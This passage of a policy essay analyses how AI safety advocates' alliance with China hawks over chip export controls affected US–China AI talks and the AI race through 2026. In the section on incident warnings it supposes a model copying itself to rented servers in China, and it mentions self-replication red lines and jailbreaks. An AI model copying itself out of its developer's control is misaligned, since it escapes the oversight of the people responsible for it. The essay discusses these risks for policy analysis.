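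| Superintelligence | Some wanted a ban, others slower steps | An American lead | No ban |

Safety advocates came close to winning only where the hawks already agreed with them, but the hawks did not cause all of their other defeats. Trump, Republican leaders and the argument over state laws held up binding standards, and all three obstacles would have existed without any contact between the two camps. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's one victory came from a judge. Hawkish arguments hurt safety advocates most directly on superintelligence, where fear of China is the main reason to reject a pause.

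There is little sign that the alliance gave safety advocates leverage over hawks. Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed all three chip bills in July without publicly asking for anything in return. A threat to withdraw its endorsement would not have been very believable, because the group wanted the bills for its own reasons. The endorsement was also easy to replace, since the bills had sponsors in both parties and the support of American Compass and Heritage Action.

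Democratic senators had more bargaining power. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans cannot pass the defence bill alone, and Democrats could have asked for a safety measure in exchange for their support. Elizabeth Warren wants limits on AI development at home as well as tighter chip controls, but she promised to fight for the limits in the next Congress. By then the chip bills may already be law, in which case the hawks would no longer need her vote for them.

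## US–China talks on AI risk

Elizabeth Warren also wanted a law to stop the president from offering China's government advanced chips in a deal. On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House, she and Chuck Schumer called for votes on the chip bills. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) quotes Schumer's complaint that Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". Two days later the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks of AI.

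Some critics of the alliance between safety advocates and China hawks say that chip controls make US–China talks on AI risk harder or impossible. The history of the talks partly supports this, but they have also stopped and started for other reasons.

### Unofficial meetings

Experts from the two countries discussed AI risk several years before their governments did. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began a series of meetings on AI and security in 2019. In 2023, staff from OpenAI and Anthropic met Chinese specialists privately in Geneva. Diplomats call such meetings "track two" because participants don't speak for their governments and can raise ideas without committing anyone to them.

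The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which leading computer scientists started in October 2023. At its second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and others proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. Among other things, a system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. Neither government adopted the red lines. But the scientists kept meeting, including in Shanghai in July 2025, when there were no official talks. Every meeting has taken place since the October 2022 chip controls, so the controls did not stop Chinese scientists from working with Americans on safety.

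### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to start official talks on AI. Their governments held one round, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

The two countries agreed on one point in 2024. When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November, both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because neither country had announced any plan to give that decision to a machine. It included no way to verify compliance, and the two governments did not build on it over the following year.

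### The gap in 2025

Official talks on AI risk lapsed when Trump took office. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. China signed the summit's closing statement, but the United States refused to. In July the White House published an AI action plan, "Winning the Race". Three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Trump and Xi announced nothing on AI risk when they met in South Korea that October.

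### Three summits in 2026

Talks resumed after Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Scholars at Fudan University thought the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising. American specialists were more cautious. DigiChina's *Forum*, which collects their reactions, refers to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

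MacCarthy hoped the dialogue would begin just before a July AI conference in Shanghai, but the two sides did not meet until September. It was the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The session was part of a round of trade negotiations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported, citing a briefing by China's commerce ministry.

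At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). The two governments still agreed to hold another round of talks by November and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

The two governments published nearly identical accounts of this agreement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the two sides had agreed on that term, but the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people compare the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Washington and Moscow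 knew what they would use theirs for, whereas neither account of the new agreement explains what counts as an incident.

On 17 November the next round was still due, and neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report). This is much broader than the Lima statement, which was only about nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer, because people can disagree about which actions are major and how closely a human has to be involved. Neither side has explained how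 the pledge will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### How controls could damage the talks

The critics argue that the controls convince Beijing that Washington is hostile, so Beijing suspects that American proposals on AI safety are another way of holding China back. In their account, Chinese researchers who agree with those proposals then lose influence at home because they seem to be repeating a rival's arguments.

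China has publicly objected to US chip controls. In July 2026, Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang responded to the three chip bills by saying that Beijing rejected the insertion of "negative content about China" into the defence bill. Chow also quotes him telling the United States to "stop blocking and hobbling Chinese companies". The response to the remote-access rules of 16 November was harsher. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of having "generalized the concept of national security" and threatened countermeasures (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The foreign ministry called the rules "economic coercion" that ran counter to the two countries' common understandings, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026).

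These statements all concern trade, supply chains and sovereignty, and none of the quoted remarks includes a threat to leave the AI talks. In September, two months after the embassy's protest, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI through the new dialogue. Xinhua's Japanese-language service (2026) reported that he also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. China has more allies at the UN than in a two-way meeting with the United States, so this preference may have nothing to do with chips.

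The evidence for the second step is mixed. In October 2023, one day after the Commerce Department announced tighter chip controls, Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative. It called for safe AI under human control and opposed using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the supply of AI technology. Chinese officials evidently see chip controls and AI safety as connected, but they still made a safety proposal and included their complaint about the controls in it.

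Some Chinese commentators are suspicious of the talks. Asia Times reported that state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for the September discussions because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July, and expected Washington to tighten its controls despite the talks. American arguments for the talks may have encouraged this suspicion, since Chinese officials can also read the arguments that are well suited to persuading China hawks. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials recommended the talks as a source of insight into Beijing's "advances, risks and vulnerabilities".

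The third step is the hardest to support. Zilan Qian's objection to calling export controls "AI safety" suggests how it could happen. A Chinese researcher who praises Anthropic's safety work, for example, is praising a company that campaigns to keep chips from China. According to MacCarthy, Chinese authorities have told people to uninstall Anthropic's models because of security flaws that the authorities say allow American surveillance.

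But China's safety field grew under the controls. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments that December, and in early 2025 Chinese institutions formed a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The field might have grown faster without the controls, or the controls may have helped by giving Beijing a reason to show other countries that it was the more responsible power.

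Qian's warning is mostly about presenting the 2022 controls as an AI safety measure. Hawks would have wanted the controls whatever safety advocates said. If Americans had defended them only as a way to weaken China's army, Chinese officials would have been just as angry but would have had less reason to connect the controls with AI safety. Safety advocates can therefore probably be blamed for less damage than the controls themselves caused, and they could avoid most of the damage they are responsible for by describing the controls differently.

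### Taiwan, trade and American disinterest

Beijing has broken off other talks with the United States, citing Taiwan. In August 2022, two months before the first chip controls, it cancelled several military meetings and suspended cooperation on climate change after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because Washington was selling weapons to Taiwan. The cancelled talks had little to do with Taiwan in either case, so Beijing could cancel AI talks over it as well, even if there were no chip controls.

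Trade explains more about the recent talks. In 2025 the two countries were fighting over tariffs and rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and a truce late that year made the summits of 2026 possible. According to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China*, Xi's aims in May 2026 included extending the truce and preventing new tariffs and export controls. A dialogue on AI was a way for both leaders to show that relations were improving while conceding little.

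Each side's choice of delegates also affected what they could discuss. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, who had publicly explained the Biden administration's chip strategy in 2022, led the American team in Geneva with Seth Center of the State Department. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team. A diplomat responsible for relations with the United States was likely to complain about the chip controls when facing an official associated with them. People who test AI models professionally might have had a different conversation.

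In 2026 the two governments assigned the talks on AI risk to their trade negotiators. Berkowitz reports that Bessent worked on the incident channel in the meetings before the September summit. Unlike the Geneva delegates, trade officials meet regularly and have the attention of both presidents. But they also negotiate over tariffs and chips, so a dispute over either could easily disrupt the talks on AI.

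The simplest explanation for the gap in 2025 is that the Trump administration didn't want talks. Vance meant his remark in Paris for everyone there, not just China, and the administration had lost interest in AI safety at home too. Fear of losing a race with China may have contributed to that loss of interest. If so, the critics are partly right about security framing, though the harm came through Washington's attitude rather than Beijing's.

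### Did the talks follow the controls?

If chip controls were the main obstacle, talks should have stalled when Washington tightened them and recovered when it loosened them.

| Date | Chip policy | Official talks on AI |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | US tightens controls | China joins the US in signing a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park; Biden and Xi agree to hold talks |
| May 2024 | Controls remain | Geneva talks |
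| November–December 2024 | US tightens controls again | Lima statement, two weeks before the new controls |
| April 2025 | US restricts the H20 | None |
| July–December 2025 | US agrees to allow the H20, then the H200 | None |
| May 2026 | No new controls announced at the summit | Agreement to launch a dialogue |
| September 2026 | Chip bills pending in Congress | First session; agreement on an incident channel |
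| November 2026 | US restricts remote access | Pledge on military AI, three days later |

The table shows the expected pattern only on a very loose reading. The two countries held no talks in early 2025, when the controls were tight, but did hold talks in 2026, after Trump decided to allow H200 sales. The May summit also fits, since neither side announced new export controls or tariffs at the time (Heritage Foundation, 2026).

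Several rows show the opposite pattern. Biden and Xi agreed to start talks less than a month after Washington tightened the controls in October 2023. Washington loosened them twice in the second half of 2025, but Trump and Xi did not agree to a dialogue until May 2026. The clearest case is from November 2026, when the Commerce Department issued its remote-access rules on the day Trump left for Asia (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day. Xi had greeted Trump at the airport, and two days after the threat they held a meeting that Ng (2026) describes as friendly in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

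Even a perfect match between the timing of controls and talks would not show that one affects the other. The trade truce probably encouraged both the looser controls and the renewed talks. Governments also plan around summits. The Biden administration announced new controls two weeks after the Lima meeting, and officials may have waited to avoid spoiling it. If so, the controls did threaten the talks, even though the timing doesn't show it. There have also been so few official meetings that a single chance cancellation could change the pattern.

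Counting meetings also misses what happens in them. The Geneva talks went ahead despite the controls, but the Chinese delegation used part of its only session with the Americans to protest against the controls. That is better evidence of damage than anything in the table. Knowing which safety questions Chinese delegates have refused to discuss, and their stated reasons, would be more useful still, but neither government has published a record of the talks.

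### Controls as a bargaining chip

Some people who want an agreement with China support export controls on chips because the controls could help secure one. China would like them lifted, so the United States could offer to do that in return for limits on dangerous AI. On this view, lifting them before a deal would leave the United States with less to offer.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, partly because of smuggling but mainly because they focus on hardware, which matters less to AI progress than it used to. If that is right, Beijing would concede little to have them lifted. Beijing's reluctance to let its companies buy the H200 gives this some support, and Bessent complained of a "paucity of orders".

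But Chatham House probably overstates its case. China's government has threatened countermeasures over remote access to chips, which it would be unlikely to do if those chips made no difference. Chinese companies have also gone to great trouble to use Nvidia's best chips in other countries, and Washington has not offered China those chips. Beijing may want to refuse second-best chips that would hurt Huawei and still care a lot about the best ones.

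A bigger problem is that Washington has so far used the controls to bargain over trade. In July 2025, it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China again as part of trade talks. That November, it suspended a rule that extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies, while China suspended new controls on rare earths. Both cases show that export controls are useful in negotiations, but the United States announced no Chinese concession on AI safety in either. An administration worried about magnets and tariffs will use its bargaining power on those issues.

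The alliance with the hawks makes it harder to trade chip controls for a treaty with China. No promise from Beijing about safety is likely to persuade most hawks to let China have more chips. The bills in the planned defence package would also take some of the decision away from the president. Trump would be unable to offer Xi Blackwell-class chips while the AI OVERWATCH Act's ban on them lasted. Warren and Schumer regard this as an advantage because they think he would make a bad deal. It is a drawback for safety advocates who hope for a treaty, though Congress could write an exception for a verified agreement on AI. The main descriptions of the three bills mention no such exception.

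The threat of further controls may be more useful in negotiations than the existing ones. If Beijing wants to prevent new restrictions, as CSIS thinks, Washington could offer to hold off on them without selling China any more chips. But Chinese officials would have to believe the offer, and the Commerce Department's timing in November gave them little reason to think that attending summits protects China from new controls.

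### What the two countries can discuss safely

A hawk can reasonably worry that talks about safety will teach Chinese developers how to build better models, but the risk depends a great deal on the topic. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) assesses topics by whether working on them together would advance dangerous abilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to do harm. It identifies two that look suitable: methods for verifying what the other side is doing with AI, and shared protocols, such as agreed procedures for developing and testing models safely.

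The official agenda overlaps with this list. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, discuss how to keep humans in command, and set up the alert channel (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). MacCarthy suggests they begin by sharing information about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, without expecting to agree on anything at first.

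| Topic | What each side could share | What it could keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | What happened and who may be in danger | How the model works |
| Testing | How to design a reliable test, and how jailbreaks get past safeguards in general | Questions that contain weapons knowledge; scores of unreleased models |
| Safety procedures | When developers should pause, and who has to approve a release | Training methods |
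| Human control of weapons | Who must authorise an attack | Plans and targets |
| Verification | Ways to check chips and data centres, such as location checks | Customers' data and model weights |

Sharing tests and jailbreak details can create risks. A developer can train its model on a good test and so improve whatever ability the test measures. Jailbreak details help people who repair safeguards, but also people who want to break them. Testers in each country can reduce these risks by sharing their methods but writing their own questions.

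Alignment research is a harder case, because a technique that makes a model follow its developer's intentions usually also makes it a better product. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT. Scientists in both countries publish much of this work, so official talks would add little to what Chinese developers can already read. But a hawk could fairly object to American companies sharing unpublished techniques.

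Incident warnings are the easiest place to start. Suppose an American developer finds that one of its models has copied itself to rented servers in China. The developer could send the Chinese government the servers' addresses and ask for a shutdown without explaining how it trained the model. The Chinese government would learn that an American company had lost control of a model, which would embarrass the company, but not how to build one. For this to work, someone in Beijing has to be responsible for answering such messages at any hour, and both governments have to have decided beforehand that a model copying itself warrants a warning.

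## Whether the alliance speeds up the AI race

A warning channel between Washington and Beijing would help after a developer lost control of a model, but AI safety advocates would rather developers took enough time to prevent this. Many support chip controls because they think an American lead would provide that time. Critics, including some in the safety movement, think the controls and the accompanying talk of a race will leave everyone with less time.

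### Time to be careful

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published the best-known version of the argument in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expected AI systems to take over AI research and improve from roughly human level to far beyond it, perhaps within months. Developers might then need to stop for six months to check that they could trust the systems, or use much of their computing power for safety research. He thought American developers could do this if they led China by two years, but with a two-month lead they would have "no margin at all for safety" and would almost certainly rush ahead.

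Aschenbrenner thought a treaty was unrealistic. He argued that by the time both governments took AI seriously enough to sign one, they would also know that a few months' lead could bring lasting military superiority, and each would suspect the other of cheating. He wanted the United States to pull so far ahead that China could not hope to win, and then offer a deal. It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous technology. Lawfare noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his forecasts, so he had a financial reason to want people to believe them.

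Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument to ChinaTalk in February 2025. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, "Maybe we can spend six months of those two years" on making American systems safe. He preferred to extend the American lead by holding its rival back rather than by speeding up, because speeding up leaves developers less time to be careful. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he called the extra time a lead provides a "buffer". He considered stopping or substantially slowing AI everywhere "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on.

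He also thinks it is easier to restrain a few American companies than two rival governments. Congress can put OpenAI, Google and Anthropic under the same law, so that none of them falls behind the others by being careful, but nobody can impose a law on both the United States and China. This part of the argument works only if Congress passes such a law.

Amodei and Aschenbrenner disagree about how much chips matter. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans would require millions of chips, and argued that only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting them. Aschenbrenner praised the controls but expected China to make adequate chips of its own, and possibly to build power stations for them faster than the United States could. He thought the main American advantage was better training methods, which might soon be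 worth as much as 10 or even 100 times the computing power. He also thought Chinese spies could easily steal those methods, so he considered improving security at the AI companies most urgent.

### A rival that refuses to lose

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject the idea of winning the AI race. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt chaired the national commission that wanted the United States to be two generations ahead in chips, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI. They argue that China would see an American project close to superintelligence as a threat to its survival, whether the Americans kept control of the system or lost it, and would therefore sabotage the project. China might corrupt a training run, then attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort fire missiles at it. They expect the United States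 to do the same to a Chinese project.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it could keep both countries from trying to dominate. To make the standoff more stable, the paper recommends building data centres far from cities and letting each side inspect the other's. It acknowledges that governments would still have to decide how much progress justifies an attack.

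On this view, the large lead that Aschenbrenner wants for safety would provoke the attack. He too warned that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous", but he hoped an offer to China would come in time. Hendrycks and colleagues still want export controls and location checks on chips, mainly to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states. China should also want that, though Hendrycks and colleagues' example of smuggling is a shipment from Singapore to China.

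Hendrycks and his co-authors were partly answering the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 it recommended a programme to develop AI that matches or surpasses people, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Hendrycks and his co-authors objected that satellites could easily spot such a project, that many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese citizens, and that Beijing would not wait for it to succeed. They also feared that officials in a race would accept a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control of the AI. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, which is over 30,000 times lower.

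The commission's proposal is the clearest example of official support for a race. But Hendrycks, a safety advocate, used the language of national security to argue against it, so security framing doesn't always favour going faster.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how competition affects safety. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

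A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the other team to overtake. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which would then be its chance of success. If it stays behind, it can expect s(1 − e). The temptation disappears when these are equal:

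s − Δ = s(1 − e), so s = Δ/e

The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1. The following example uses invented numbers. The United States leads China and then tightens its chip controls.

| | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (Δ/e) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Lead grows, enmity unchanged | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 33% |
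| Lead grows, enmity rises somewhat | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Lead grows, enmity rises to the maximum | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 60% |

The controls reduce the risk only if they raise the lead by a larger percentage than they raise enmity. Here the lead grew by a third, so if enmity also rises by a third, the benefit is cancelled, and if it rises by more, the controls do harm. However, in the model a lead of 1 would allow total safety at any level of enmity, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner hopes for. Nobody knows how to measure the lead or the enmity between the United States and China, so the model can't show whether the real controls have helped.

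The paper supports the claim that fewer rivals are safer. If teams' capabilities vary randomly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, its formula gives an average risk of 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to 42 and 67 percent, so five teams at half the maximum enmity are about as dangerous as two at the maximum.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and maximum enmity, the average risk is 50 percent if neither team knows its own or the other's capabilities, and 67 percent if both teams know both. Teams that find out they are nearly level take the biggest risks. This is a reason for some caution about publishing precise comparisons of American and Chinese AI models, such as CAISI's. It is a weaker objection to inspections that enforce an agreed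 limit, because their model of the race doesn't include such agreements.

In the model, the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is of the second team, whichever country that team is from. Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier. If the two best teams are both American and nearly level, they will cut corners to beat each other, and chip controls that hold back a Chinese company in fourth place won't change that. A bigger lead over China helps only if something makes the American companies behave more like one team. Binding safety standards could do that, but Congress has not passed any.

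### The critics' case

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, argues in The Cairo Review that the export controls on chips have cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars and encouraged Huawei to rebuild the whole supply chain inside China. Washington justified the controls partly by claiming that the first country to build human-level AI would gain a decisive advantage. Triolo thinks this claim is creating the arms race it describes, because if both countries believe it, neither can let the other get there first. He also fears that if Beijing thought American companies were about to win with chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise have considered.

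Triolo points out that Amodei once shared this concern. In 2017 Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". When ChinaTalk asked how he had come to support the controls, he said that he still worried about a race and that a close one would be the most dangerous.

*Against Aschenbrenner* similarly argues that the account of national security in *Situational Awareness* makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. The essay draws on Nathan Sears, who concluded that governments failed to remove threats to humanity's survival in the twentieth century because they put national security ahead of humanity as a whole.

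On the Effective Altruism Forum, a student of international relations criticised "AGI realism", Aschenbrenner's name for his own position, which the student thought Amodei shared. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) The student accepted that export controls could coexist with cooperation and objected more to the language used to defend them. For example, people reacted to DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025 mainly as a Chinese success and paid less attention to the risk of giving away the weights of powerful models. OpenAI's o3-mini, released at about the same time, attracted much less notice, although it was the company's first model to reach "medium" risk on its test of autonomy.

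The student also suspected that the controls had pushed DeepSeek to find more efficient ways of training, which would help everyone build powerful AI sooner. Amodei disputes this, writing that DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, within a factor of two or three of what the big American companies had, and that chip shortages were not the main reason for its innovations. But if DeepSeek was not very short of chips, the controls had not done much to hold it back by January 2025. Amodei answers that the controls would matter more once the best models needed millions of chips.

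People disagree about Nvidia's warning that the controls help Huawei mostly because they expect very powerful AI at different times. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but he expected the critical period to be over by 2030 at the latest. If he is right about both dates, a stronger Huawei in 2037 is a minor drawback. But if powerful AI doesn't arrive until 2040, the United States will have given up its hold on China's chip supply before that hold was most useful.

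Beijing wanted its own chip industry regardless of US export controls. It set up a national investment fund for chipmakers in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 controls, and it discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 and H200 when Washington offered them. The controls probably made the effort more urgent and gave Huawei guaranteed customers, but lifting them would not have ended the effort.

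### How large is the lead?

Available estimates put the American lead well below the two years that Aschenbrenner and Amodei discussed. In January 2025 Amodei judged that DeepSeek's V3 was close to American models 7 to 10 months older. CAISI's evaluations put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind in May 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about six months behind in July.

These estimates use different methods and models, so the small decline may mean nothing. They do suggest the lead did not grow much in those 18 months. The controls may still have prevented it from shrinking, and Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), calls them a major contributor to the overall American lead. This is hard to test because Chinese companies also had smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and answers copied from American models.

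If American developers have an eight-month lead and spend six months of it on safety, they will have two months left. Aschenbrenner said that a lead that short would leave them no margin for safety at all. Even for a much shorter pause, they would need some confidence that Chinese developers were not catching up faster than expected.

The gap in chipmaking is wider. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that Huawei's Ascend 910B cost about $17,000 and performed like Nvidia's A100, while an H100 was about three times as good for $20,000 to $25,000, so China was paying two to three times as much for the same computing power. He thought China could afford this, because chips account for only 50 to 60 percent of the price of a data centre, and manufacturing for only a small part of the price of a chip. Quantity was the bigger uncertainty. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress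 in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In January 2026 Amodei still put China several years behind in producing the best chips in large numbers.

Chinese developers have said much the same. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. The Tencent executive made the same complaint a year later. These statements are good evidence that the controls hurt Chinese companies, and they count against the claim that the controls only made those companies more efficient.

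But the US government has been undoing part of the export controls' effect. Amodei argued in early 2025 that smugglers could bring tens of thousands of chips into China, but hardly a million. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had licensed nearly 880,000 for export there, though few had reached the mainland by November.

### Has anyone used the lead to slow down?

No leading American developer is known to have stopped training stronger models because its lead over China gave it time. Anthropic came closest in April 2026, when it gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations so that they could fix their software before hackers had anything similar. That delayed a public release by about two months, but Anthropic kept developing new models and released Mythos 5 in June, reportedly after declining a government request to wait. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 that month only because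 the government asked it to.

Defenders of the argument can reply that it is too early to slow down. Aschenbrenner wanted developers to save their lead for when AI systems begin to improve themselves very quickly. But a company that plans to pause later will face more pressure then than it does now, both from its investors and from American rivals that may not plan to pause.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes requiring independent tests of the largest models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and letting the government block any model that fails. Using the lead for safety would then not depend on anyone's restraint. He wants this alongside the AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts. In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing those two bills but had not agreed on binding tests. If it passed the bills without the tests, American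 companies would have a longer lead but no new obligation to use it for safety.

### The controls and the rhetoric

In the race model, chip controls increase the American lead by slowing Chinese developers, and they probably also increase enmity, judging by Beijing's protests. Talk of a race doesn't directly increase the lead, and any effect it has on relations with China is likely to be harmful. When Amodei told Bloomberg in January 2026 that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", the remark itself did not reduce China's supply of chips, but officials in Beijing could reasonably have concluded that he saw their country as an enemy.

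Safety advocates could defend such language if it were needed to get the controls passed, but it probably isn't, because the hawks were already using it and had their own reasons to want the controls. Advocates could instead support the same bills as a way to know where dangerous technology is and keep it from terrorists, which is how Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend presenting chip security.

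Talk of a race with China also affects what Americans are willing to require of their own companies. Amodei told ChinaTalk that opponents of AI legislation say China will jump ahead if America slows down, and he called their argument "absolutely correct". He hoped that export controls would weaken it by giving the United States time to spare. Nearly four years after the first controls, House Speaker Mike Johnson still used the argument to reject a moratorium. A longer lead may not change this, because people who think losing any of it would be a disaster will object to slowing down however long the lead is.

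The alliance's share of the blame is harder to judge. The companies would be competing for customers and investors even if China had no AI industry, and opponents of the export controls also talk about a race. The White House published "Winning the Race" in the same month that it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China, and Jensen Huang defends chip sales as a way to keep American leadership. Washington would have heard this message without safety advocates, but they are known for worrying about AI, so those who repeat it make it easier for others to believe that racing is the safe choice.
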